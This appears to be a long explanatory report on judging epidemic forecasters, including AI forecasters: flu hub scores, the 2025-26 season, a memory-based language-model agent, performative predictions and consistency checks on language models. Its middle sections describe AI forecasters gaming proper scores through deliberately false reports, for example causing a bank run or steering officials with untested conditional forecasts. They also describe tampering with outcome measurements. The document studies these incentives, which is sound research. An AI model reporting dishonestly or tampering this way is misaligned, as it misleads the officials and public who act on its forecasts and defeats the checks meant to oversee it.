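| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 1.02 | 0.61 | 63% | 78% |
| UVAFluX-Ensemble | 1.27 | 1.11 | 64% | 41% |

Ten individual models qualified in both seasons. Their rankings by relative WIS in the two seasons have a correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order, so the first season's record was a useful guide to the second. However, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, a model of how infection spreads, went from slightly worse than the baseline to first place. Weaker teams may have been more likely to drop out after the first season, so the ten may not be typical.

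Relative WIS can improve while forecasts get worse. The ensemble's WIS on the log scale worsened from 0.33 to 0.44, but its relative WIS improved from 0.82 to 0.77 because the baseline deteriorated even more. Someone who follows a leading AI only through its relative score could miss a decline in the same way.

A model may also keep its name after its developers change the program. InfluPaint, a machine-learning model from the University of North Carolina, was 5% worse than the baseline in 2022–23. By 2024–25, its developers had changed the algorithm and the training data. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), it had the best WIS of 36 models that season and ranked 11th on relative WIS. Its 2022–23 record is therefore weak evidence of the later version's accuracy, and the same will be true of its 2024–25 record if the developers change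 it again.

### The winter of 2025–26

Flu admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025. ContagionLive (2026) gives an early count of 19,053 for the week ending 20 December. The first count for the following week was 33,301, a rise of 75%. CDC reports that the ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals did not capture either this rise or the fall in mid-January.

At least half the models that forecast national admissions on 10 December must have set their upper limits for the peak week too low, so the miss wasn't caused by just a few bad models. The ensemble's upper limit is the median of the individual models' upper limits, and actual admissions exceeded it.

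Google's model could have been in either half. It ranked first on its average score over the season, and Martinson and colleagues likewise describe how their AI-written models did over the whole season. Peak weeks count heavily in the WIS, so a model that did far worse than its rivals in late December would have had trouble finishing first. But it could still have finished first if its intervals also missed, as long as they missed by less. A fair check would compare Google's coverage and WIS with the ensemble's in just those weeks. Delphi plots each model's average WIS by forecast date, including both of Google's entries, and the hub's archive contains the intervals.

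RSV hospitalisations usually peak in December or January, but CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* (2026) found that they peaked in late February that season. Google's ensemble still led the RSV leaderboard, so its lead didn't depend on the usual timing. This adds only a little evidence, because a late season is a much smaller change than a new virus.

*Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* (2026) reports that most flu viruses had also drifted, meaning they had changed in ways that make existing immunity less effective, and that vaccination reduced the risk of hospitalisation by only 27%. The data were also incomplete. When CDC published its forecast on 7 January, 25 states had reports for the latest week from fewer than 80% of their hospitals. Forecasters had to work out whether a lower figure meant fewer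 patients or fewer reports, just as admissions were about to fall.

In response to its failure, the ensemble's intervals didn't widen much in proportion to the admissions it forecast. On 10 December, its range for the third week after the latest data was 5,400 to 26,800 admissions, so the top was 5.0 times the bottom. The equivalent range on 7 January was 18,100 to 64,300, which was wider in absolute terms, but the top was only 3.6 times the bottom.

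The narrower range may have been reasonable, because admissions that have already doubled or tripled have less room to grow. But it appeared in the same publication as CDC's warning that recent forecasts had done badly.

New Zealand's forecasters had similar trouble in 2025. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* reports that their COVID-19 forecasts were slow to pick up the rise in hospitalisations. For flu and RSV, the real-time estimates were least accurate near the peaks, when they suggested the epidemics were still growing.

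### An agent that learns from its mistakes

A forecaster that recovers quickly after a regime shift may be more useful than one that is slightly better in calm weeks. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent built to recover quickly from such shifts. Each week, the agent predicts whether COVID-19 hospitalisations in a US state will rise or fall substantially, rise or fall moderately, or stay stable.

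The agent keeps a memory of past forecasts and outcomes, while the underlying language model stays fixed during the test. When an outcome arrives, the agent records one sentence on what should have led it to the right answer. Every four weeks it turns recurring lessons into rules, and it tracks how often each rule has been right. Before a new forecast, it looks up similar cases and gives half weight to those from earlier variant periods.

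In one example, the agent forecast hospitalisations in Florida in June 2022, a week after the BA.5 variant began to spread. The state had been stable in four of the previous five weeks, and the language model alone predicted that it would stay stable. The agent found two earlier cases that had ended in a rise, one from Florida's first Omicron wave and one from neighbouring Georgia the week before. It also had a rule for new variants in states with low vaccination, which had been right 71% of the time over 14 weeks. The agent correctly predicted a moderate rise.

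The table gives the share of correct answers in each variant period. The static model is the same language model without the memory.

| Variant period | Static model | EpiEvolve | COVID-19 hub ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 59% | 62% | 39% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 71% | 75% | 46% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 64% | 69% | 47% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 43% | 56% | 14% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 46% | 58% | 17% |
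| All periods | 56% | 63% | 33% |

Memory helped most after the BA.5 shift, when the static model did worst. Lu and colleagues found that after a new variant arrived, the static model took an average of five weeks to reach the accuracy it would later settle at, while EpiEvolve took two. Updating the language model's weights during the test helped much less than memory did, raising overall accuracy to 57%.

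Lu and colleagues tested the agent retrospectively, replaying June 2021 to December 2022 in order and revealing each week's outcomes only after the agent had made all its forecasts for that week. This kept future outcomes out of the agent's memory, but not necessarily out of the language model's original training text. They trained the model, Qwen3-14B, for the task on data up to May 2021, but it came out in 2025, so its original training text may well have described all five variant periods.

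That leak would affect the static model too, so it can't easily explain why the memory helped. Lu and colleagues also tried three values for each of three settings, and their chosen value was best every time, which suggests some tuning to the test. But even the worst alternative scored 61%, well above the static model. The recovery times are less certain because the 4,050 forecasts in the test covered only four changes of variant.

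The comparison with the hub's ensemble is much weaker. The ensemble forecasts numbers, so Lu and colleagues converted each of its 23 quantiles into one of the five trends and took the most common trend as its answer. This discards most of the information about the ensemble's uncertainty. In the BA.5 period the ensemble scored 14%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Either its errors were very consistent or the conversion made it look worse than it was.

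The test also doesn't cover the failure that mattered most at the hubs. Every method in the table did better in the first Omicron wave than in the Delta period, even though the hub's case forecasts failed during that wave. A forecaster can get a perfect score for predicting a substantial rise without knowing whether admissions will double or increase tenfold. The agent also gives no intervals, so its accuracy can't show whether it became less confident when the variant changed.

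### Watching for missed intervals

People can watch for such failures by counting missed intervals. If a sound forecaster's misses are independent, the chance that at least three of four 95% intervals will miss is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005

Suppose a hub flags a state when its intervals miss three times in a four-week block. Across 50 states and six separate blocks per season, the hub would expect a false alarm about once every seven years, so a flag would be a good reason to stop trusting that state's intervals.

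Independence between misses is a reasonable assumption only for some forecasts, such as one-week forecasts for a single state, where each outcome arrives before the next forecast is due. A forecaster that made full use of each miss would widen or move its next interval until the chance of another miss was back to 5%. A run of misses is therefore a fault in itself, because it means the forecaster isn't adjusting fast enough. If each miss instead left a 50% chance of another the following week, a forecaster could still have 95% coverage over many seasons, but three or more misses in four weeks would happen about 2% of the time, or 40 times as often as the formula gives.

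Even a perfect forecaster can miss several times in a row at longer horizons, because it must submit three more four-week forecasts before learning the outcome of the first. A single surprise can also make forecasts for neighbouring states miss together. An evaluator can allow for both by comparing the current number of misses with the worst weeks of earlier seasons, instead of using the formula.

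A strict alarm is also slow. If a new variant cuts coverage from 95% to 50%, the chance of at least three misses in one state over the next four weeks is only 31%, so the alarm would probably not go off in that time. Lowering the threshold to two misses raises the chance to 69%, but the hub would then expect about four false alarms a season among its 50 states. Pooling the states is faster. In one week in November 2022, forecasts missed in about 37 of 52 places, and the problem was obvious without a formula.

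The delay is longest for the forecasts that give hospitals the most time to prepare. The four-week forecast that teams submitted on 10 December 2025 was for the week ending 3 January, and the first data for that week were due on 7 January. An alarm triggered by three missed four-week forecasts could not have gone off before 21 January, six weeks after the first of them was submitted. That season, admissions peaked about six weeks after they began to rise. With one-week forecasts, the alarm could have gone off on 31 December at the earliest, still after the peak week had ended.

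Missed intervals show that a forecaster is unreliable, but not whether its next forecast will be too high or too low. CDC issued its own warning on 7 January and repeated it in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 14, 2026* (2026). The misses that prompted the warning happened while admissions were rising, but the next failure came as they were falling. A manager who had responded to the December miss by adding 50% to every forecast would have prepared for even more patients just as admissions fell.

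An alarm can also use other information. EpiEvolve starts revising its rules when its average error is unusually high or when public data show a new dominant variant. During the test, the variant data triggered four revisions and the errors triggered three. Without the detector that triggers these revisions, recovery took a week longer on average. A new variant can be identified before the forecaster has made any mistakes, so people could use this information to treat forecast intervals with more caution in advance.

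Someone also has to act when checks show that forecasts are failing. CDC's real-time checks showed very low coverage for COVID-19 case forecasts in November 2020, but CDC kept publishing them for another 13 months, through repeated failures.

### Is it enough to fail less than the others?

Defenders of an AI forecaster could reply that the human-built models failed in the same weeks. A hospital has to plan with some forecast, so it should use whichever one loses the least accuracy. The human-built models' failure also weakens Hatch's argument that machines rely on past data when conditions are changing, since those models relied on past data too.

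The reply is right about which forecaster to choose. In the COVID-19 case forecasts, the ensemble was more accurate than the baseline even while cases were rising, so people who switched from it to last week's count would on average have done worse. If Google's model missed the December peak by less than the ensemble did, that miss would be no reason to go back to the ensemble.

Besides choosing a forecaster, the manager needs to know how often its intervals miss during a surge. If the best available 95% interval has a 50% chance of missing, the manager should keep more beds in reserve than its upper limit suggests. A ranking doesn't show the miss rate, because every model could lose half its coverage without any change in the order.

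The forecaster with the best score may also not have the most reliable uncertainty estimates, as in the example of forecasters A and B. In the 2022–23 flu season, MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had the best relative WIS, at 0.61, but its 95% intervals contained only 78% of outcomes. UMass-trends_ensemble ranked sixth, at 0.80, but its intervals contained 89%. A planner who wanted the most likely number of patients had good reason to use the first model, but one who wanted a safe upper limit might have preferred the second.

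People can partly correct a model's overconfidence without forecasting better than it does. They can measure how much wider the intervals in its old forecasts needed to be to contain 95% of outcomes, then widen new ones by the same amount. This works if the model is overconfident to about the same degree every week. The flu ensemble's overconfidence varied, so a single correction based on the season's average would have made its intervals too wide in calm weeks and left them too narrow in a surge.

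A forecaster would do better to widen its intervals as a turn became more likely. Evaluators can test for this by grouping past forecasts by interval width, relative to the median forecast, and checking whether the widest intervals came just before the sharpest changes. Lopez and colleagues suggest that forecasters estimate the epidemic's current phase and account for it, and they advise officials to combine case forecasts with other evidence, such as hospital admissions and estimates of the current reproduction number. Grouping by width has a practical advantage over grouping by phase, because a manager can see the width of this week's interval but may not learn until later whether the epidemic had already peaked.

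## What if the forecast changes the outcome?

In September 2014, the CDC warned that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 reported cases of Ebola by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 cases, even counting neighbouring Guinea. The CDC's number was far too high as a forecast, but governments sent help partly because of the warning, so the low count may mean that it worked.

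A self-defeating forecast makes the event it predicts less likely, usually because people take precautions, while a self-fulfilling forecast makes it more likely. Either effect makes it harder to judge a forecaster by outcomes. The problem may grow as forecasters improve, because people are more likely to act on a forecast they trust.

### Warnings that may have prevented what they predicted

*Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* traces CDC's figure to a spreadsheet model that carried the summer's rapid growth forward. The same model suggested that transmission would fall if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or similar places and burials were safe, and that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of cases. By March 2015, ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid.

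In *Ebola in West Africa*, CDC's account of its response, Frieden and Damon (2015) call the model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the international effort. They add that the model's other projection, which assumed urgent action, was close to the actual number of cases. It projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January, and they put the actual number at 8,500 to 24,000.

It is hard to say how much the warning contributed to the gap between CDC's projection and the actual outcome. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019) estimate that by about the third week of September 2014, each infected person in Liberia was infecting fewer than one other on average. CDC published its projection that same month, and most of the aid came later.

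Uekermann and colleagues tested whether Ebola had run out of people at high risk, such as health workers. Their model fitted the national totals only if high-risk people had more than 1,000 times the usual risk and accounted for nearly half of all cases, but health workers had about 100 times the usual risk and made up less than a tenth of cases. The team concluded that precautions or aid probably played a major part. They favour the idea that people became careful once Ebola reached their own community, which they could have done without hearing of any forecast.

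This uncertainty also protects bad forecasters, because anyone whose alarm proves false can say it prevented the disaster. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (Chretien et al.) reviewed 66 studies and found that most forecasts predicted many more cases than occurred. A model that assumes unchecked growth will tend to predict too many cases even if nobody reads its forecast.

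In Britain, the COVID-19 projections that Imperial College London released on 16 March 2020 had a more obvious effect. They showed demand for critical care far exceeding supply, and the government changed its strategy immediately. Critics later compared the worst projections with the actual deaths and called the model too pessimistic. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) reply that those projections described what would happen without stronger measures. Once the measures came in, the outcome could no longer show whether the projections had been right, and the same is true of CDC's Ebola figure.

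If warnings save lives, forecasters might be tempted to exaggerate. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) simulated an epidemic in which people cut their contacts in response to the forecast peak. These cuts lowered the actual peak by about 12%, compared with 8% when people responded only to current infections. Forecasts that were too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. But Record and Pershing note that trust depends on a series of forecasts, so an exaggeration that helps in one epidemic could lead people to ignore the next warning. Van Basshuysen and colleagues would credit a model afterwards for its good effects, but they oppose designing models to produce those effects.

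Self-fulfilling forecasts of epidemics are harder to document, since fear of infection generally makes people more careful. One could still occur if a forecast of full wards sent people with mild symptoms rushing to hospital. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun imagines AI companies asking a forecaster whether their rivals will keep deploying new systems cautiously. It predicts that they won't. Each company then abandons its own caution to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true.

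### How a proper score can reward a false forecast

Proper scores reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

Suppose people's reactions to a forecast mean that a stated probability p gives the event a true probability of

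q = 0.2 + 0.5p

The only accurate report is 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.1p

The best report is therefore 0, even though the event then has a 20% chance.

| Stated probability | True probability | Penalty for inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
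| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Normally a forecaster can't change how uncertain the outcome is, so it can improve its expected score only by being more accurate. Here, reporting 0 instead of 0.4 adds 0.04 to the expected penalty because the forecast is less accurate, but it also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the penalty by 0.08.

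An evaluator could catch this forecaster over many questions, because events it called impossible would happen 20% of the time. Other cases are harder to catch. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical newspaper AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In this example, a prediction of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate, because publishing any one of them would make the risk equal that number.

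Under their formula, the accurate reports of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. Reporting 100% does better, at 0.054, because it raises the true chance of a run to 94.6%. An AI that optimized only for its score would report 100% and very probably cause a run. Its record would look excellent, since about 19 of every 20 runs it predicted would happen.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an accurate report a fixed point, meaning that the forecaster still believes it after accounting for its effect on the outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper score, there are cases where the best-scoring report is not a fixed point, even when exactly one exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a fixed point between 0 and 1 almost never gives the best score.

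This is because a small lie adds a penalty equal to only the square of the inaccuracy, but changes the uncertainty roughly in proportion to the lie's size. In the first example, lowering the report from 0.40 to 0.39 adds 0.000025 for inaccuracy and removes about 0.001 of uncertainty. An accurate report could be best if a small change to it left the uncertainty the same, but that would be a coincidence.

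How far the best report can stray depends on the forecaster's influence. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' limit becomes

distance between stated and true probability ≤ L × |p − 0.5|

L is the most the true probability can move for each percentage point of change in the stated probability. The report could be off by up to 25 percentage points if L is 0.5, as in the first example, but by at most one point if L is 0.02.

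A single team at FluSight probably has little influence on the outcome, and so little to gain from distorting its forecast. The CDC's ensemble has more influence, and an AI that every hospital followed would have even more. The incentive to distort also depends on how a system is trained. ERA's search scored programs on past seasons, which no new forecast could alter, so a program couldn't raise its score by influencing outcomes. Developers who trained a system on the results of its own published forecasts could unintentionally reward it for manipulating them.

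### Can a different rule restore honesty?

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close to the truth as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the penalty for a given error then varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on a forecast near two-thirds and a few cents on one near a half. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simpler set of rules, also for yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

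Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. Hub forecasts cover hundreds or thousands of possible counts, so redesigning the WIS can't solve the problem in general.

Developers could instead change how a forecaster chooses its report, so that at each step it reports the latest true probability and ignores the effect of the new report. In the first example, a report of 0 makes the true probability 0.2. Reporting 0.2 makes it 0.3, reporting 0.3 makes it 0.35, and the reports approach the accurate value of 0.4.

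In the bank example, this procedure settles at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. Both reports are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on an arbitrary starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues still think such a system could be safer than one that picks whichever future gives it the best score. They show that prediction markets also come close to fixed points when each trader has a small share of the influence.

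Another proposal is to ask for forecasts of what would happen if the forecast had no influence. A hub could keep a random sample of forecasts sealed until the outcomes were known and train the AI only on those. But nobody could act on a sealed warning, and the AI's accuracy on sealed forecasts may not carry over to forecasts that people react to.

Accurate public forecasts have to allow for people's reactions. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compared models of US COVID-19 deaths and found that, of the features it examined, allowing for changes in behaviour and policy helped most. Most of those changes were probably reactions to the epidemic itself, but a forecaster with enough influence would also have to predict reactions to its own forecast.

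### Projecting under stated assumptions

Scientists set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020. Because outcomes depend on policy, the hub asked teams to project what would happen under stated assumptions. Each round usually had four scenarios, made by combining two levels of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. Officials could then act on the projections without making them all irrelevant, because some scenarios already included the action.

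The hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, each looking 12 to 52 weeks ahead. No scenario came true exactly. A projection could miss because the model was bad or because an assumption turned out to be false. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

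Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the true values fell between those the scenarios assumed. If two scenarios assumed that 70% and 80% of people would get vaccinated, for example, a true figure of 76% would count as a success. The scenarios succeeded on 14 of the 19 factors the researchers could check. The researchers found no suitable data for checking the assumptions about restrictions such as social distancing, which are among the factors a government most directly controls.

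When a variant not anticipated in the scenarios became dominant, the team discarded all later weeks before judging the models. This happened in half the rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. For the remaining weeks, it kept only the scenario or scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

The table gives the results for the hub's ensemble. A relative WIS below 1 means the ensemble beat the comparison. The four-week forecasts came from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub and usually used more recent data.

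| Outcome | WIS relative to baseline | WIS relative to four-week forecasts | Coverage of 95% intervals | Median coverage of individual models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 | 79% | 40% |
| Hospitalisations | 0.61 | 1.41 | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 | 78% | 42% |

The ensemble was much more reliable than its members, partly because the hub pooled their distributions, which preserves disagreement between models. But its median identified only 24% of the increases in cases, hospitalisations and deaths. The ensemble badly missed the Delta wave, even though Delta's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios assumed. It did much better in the first Omicron wave, beating the four-week forecasts for cases and hospitalisations.

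If the models were sound, projections should have been most accurate when their assumptions were closest to reality. For each round and outcome, Howerton and colleagues compared the projections they had kept, whose assumptions were closer to reality, with those they had discarded. The kept projections scored best in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, discarded projections scored at least as well, so some projections with false assumptions must have been accurate because their errors cancelled out.

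The procedure may also flatter the hub. Evaluators picked the closest scenario after seeing what had happened, whereas ordinary forecasters get only one attempt.

Rounds 14 and 15 informed the US decision to recommend updated COVID-19 boosters for a wide range of ages from September 2022. To make that decision, officials needed to know how much difference the boosters would make. Howerton and colleagues did not try to check the projected difference, and once the boosters were available, nobody could observe the same winter without them.

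### Only one condition comes true

A forecaster can exploit this gap. Suppose officials will choose whichever of two measures has the lower forecast chance of a surge, and the true chance is 30% under measure A and 95% under measure B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, officials choose A and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.21. If the forecaster instead reports 100% for A and 95% for B, officials choose B. The false forecast for A is never tested, and the expected score improves to 0.0475 because a surge under B is nearly certain.

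Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal to have decision-makers choose partly at random, so that any conditional forecast might be tested. Suppose officials took the apparently worse measure 10% of the time, and evaluators weighted the scores to correct for how rarely officials chose it. The dishonest forecaster's expected score would then be about 0.75, compared with 0.26 for an honest one. But in one decision out of ten, officials would have to impose a measure they expected to be worse.

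Even an honest answer to "what happens if X?" can mislead, because the question has two meanings. It can be about what X would indicate about the situation or about what X would cause. Suppose states order masks only when hospital admissions are already rising. Those states have an 80% chance of a surge without masks and a 65% chance with them. Other states don't order masks and have a 15% chance. Masks lower the chance by 15 percentage points in the states that order them, but a forecaster can correctly say "65% if a state orders masks, 15% if it doesn't", and a reader may conclude that masks cause surges.

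Scores can't reveal this misunderstanding, because both forecasts are accurate. The missing figure is the 80%, and no state in the example has an outcome to check it against.

The Forecasting Research Institute is studying both kinds of question. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. It found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea of a conditional question. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. They hoped to have a better measurement within months.

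They also suggested building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. In the mask example, the forecaster would give separate probabilities for states where admissions were already rising and states where they weren't. Ten yes-or-no factors would need 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for a person but little work for an AI. According to Alexander, at least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method could fail if the forecaster left out an important factor, and most of the combinations would never occur.

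The institute's *Freeciv* experiments avoid that last problem because researchers can replay each position with and without a change. Comparing the replays could therefore reveal when an AI mistakes something that merely predicts an outcome for something that causes it.

### Who controls the outcome data?

A forecaster can also influence its score by changing the measurement instead of the event. It might predict 150 admissions when 200 patients arrive. If hospitals treating 50 of them fail to report, the forecast looks perfect. Arun calls such interference measurement tampering and distinguishes it from a more direct threat, in which AI systems take control of the rewards themselves. Even his scheme for checking long-range forecasts in short steps needs a final outcome that the forecaster can't control.

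Hubs don't control the data they rely on either. Since autumn 2020, US hospitals had had to report COVID-19 data to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals no longer required to report COVID-19 data to CDC*. That requirement ended on 1 May 2024. Axios' *Turning point* (2024) noted that hospitalisations were then close to their lowest since the pandemic began, but that a new variant, KP.2, had appeared. Reporting was voluntary until 1 November, when a new Medicare rule required hospitals to report COVID-19, flu and RSV data to the CDC every week.

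The gap fell mostly outside the flu season, so it did limited harm to FluSight's record. It mattered more for COVID-19, which can also surge in summer. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* ended its 2023–24 season on 30 April instead of in September. The Scenario Modeling Hub had also lost data when Johns Hopkins University stopped producing the case and death counts it relied on. Its evaluation therefore stopped in March 2023, although some projections ran for another 11 weeks.

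These interruptions came from decisions about reporting, not from forecasters trying to improve their scores, but they show how easily a scoring system can lose the outcome data it needs. A superhuman forecaster that also managed hospital records, or advised officials on which data to collect, could affect its own score in ways that no flu team has been able to.

Hubs can reduce the risk by keeping the people and software that collect outcomes separate from those that make forecasts. They can also compare hospital admissions with a separately collected measure, such as the share of emergency visits that are for flu. If reported admissions fell as forecast while that share kept rising, an analyst would have good reason to check the hospital reports before scoring the forecasts.

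## What can be checked before the outcome is known?

A hospital manager who read the flu forecast of 10 December 2025 had to arrange staffing before the count came in above its range. At that point, the manager could check whether the forecast was consistent with the forecaster's other answers, whether the program behind it worked as its makers intended, and whether people who know the disease found it plausible. For forecasts years ahead, a recent proposal aims to reward honest answers long before the outcome is known.

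### Turning a contradiction into a sure loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Ohio's flu admissions will pass 500 next week. It gives a 50% chance that, if they do, they will pass 800 the week after, and a 40% chance that both will happen. The chance of both should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so at least one of the three answers is wrong.

To measure how bad a contradiction is, researchers treat the probabilities as prices. A ticket that pays $1 if A happens costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if both A and B happen costs 40 cents. A conditional ticket on B costs 50 cents. It pays $1 if both events happen and is refunded if A doesn't happen. A bettor can sell one ticket on both events, buy one conditional ticket and buy half a ticket on A. The table gives the bettor's profit in cents.

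| Outcome | Ticket sold on both | Conditional ticket bought | Half-ticket bought on A | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | −60 | +50 | +20 | +10 |
| A but not B | +40 | −50 | +20 | +10 |
| Not A | +40 | 0 | −30 | +10 |

The bettor gains 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the set breaks the laws of probability.

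At fixed prices the bettor could repeat these bets and win without limit. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. Write q for the product the forecaster should have given, here 0.3, and r for the answer it did give, 0.4. The guaranteed profit is then

−2 ln(√(qr) + √((1 − q)(1 − r))) ≈ 0.011

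A forecaster fails a check if it would lose at least 0.01, which is about what it loses by giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The Ohio answers barely fail. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives 89% to an event and 1% to its opposite, the total is also ten points away from 100%, but the forecaster loses 0.057, because the first answer implies an 11% chance of the opposite and the second gives it 1%.

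### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table shows the share of checks each model failed badly.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Forecasts for successive years run in the only possible direction | 42% | 16% |
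| Conditional answers obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The third check used quantities such as the men's 100-metre record, which can't get slower. Another check used Bayes' rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(B) × P(A given B). Its threshold was tighter than the others. A difference of 4 points between the two products counted as a bad failure, compared with 20 points for an event and its opposite. But GPT-4 also improved much less over GPT-3.5 on Bayes' rule than on the simpler checks, which suggests that complicated checks will keep finding faults for longer.

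For systems that are already superhuman, Fluri and colleagues' best evidence comes from chess. When they let the Leela engine examine eight times as many positions, its contradictions became 3 to 6.6 times rarer but didn't disappear. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling did.

A year later, Paleka and colleagues ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from eight language models and correlated the guaranteed losses with Brier scores, which measure forecast error. For the check in the Ohio example, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check that compares an event with its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. On the news questions, then, forecasters that contradicted themselves more on this check were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

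Over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49, only a little higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam. Much of the link may therefore simply reflect the models' general ability. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise in the answers, had higher correlations, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Even if consistency and accuracy were strongly correlated across models, making a forecaster more consistent wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks it was adjusted for, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead trained a small model to forecast better. The model's guaranteed losses fell by 15% overall but rose by 46% on events and their opposites.

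### What newer models get wrong

The best recent models pass simple checks when they have all the evidence in front of them. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records and asked about something that depended on a fact the records didn't state. In one puzzle, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model must judge from past reports whether one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together like this:

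0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

The *Gazette* has a 25.8% chance of being careful, in which case the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing. If the *Gazette* is careless, the chance of closing is 37.4%. The overall chance must be the weighted average, 30.7%.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, direct answers differed from the model's own weighted averages by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more consistent, and the two most consistent models reasoned the least.

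A forecaster that has to find its own evidence can fail much simpler checks. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search engine and asked it ForecastBench questions along with related questions they had generated. Its probabilities for an event happening and not happening should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points. When exactly one of three or more outcomes had to happen, the total was typically off by about 47 points. One likely reason is that the system researched each question separately and found different evidence each time.

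Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, about the next day's share prices. Every model's probabilities were inconsistent enough that a bettor could have guaranteed an average profit of between 0.2 and 20 cents per dollar staked, depending on the model. The models with the smallest guaranteed losses also tended to have the best Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have learned the outcomes in training, which would make them both accurate and consistent, but the most consistent one, GPT-OSS-120B, was released before the test period.

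The contradictions a tester finds depend heavily on how they ask the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 related questions about a share to GPT-OSS-120B in one message, its contradictions almost vanished. To test whether a forecaster has one consistent view, a tester should therefore ask the questions in separate sessions, so that it can't see the related ones and adjust its answers to match. Irrelevant remarks made the contradictions worse, including one from a user who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%.

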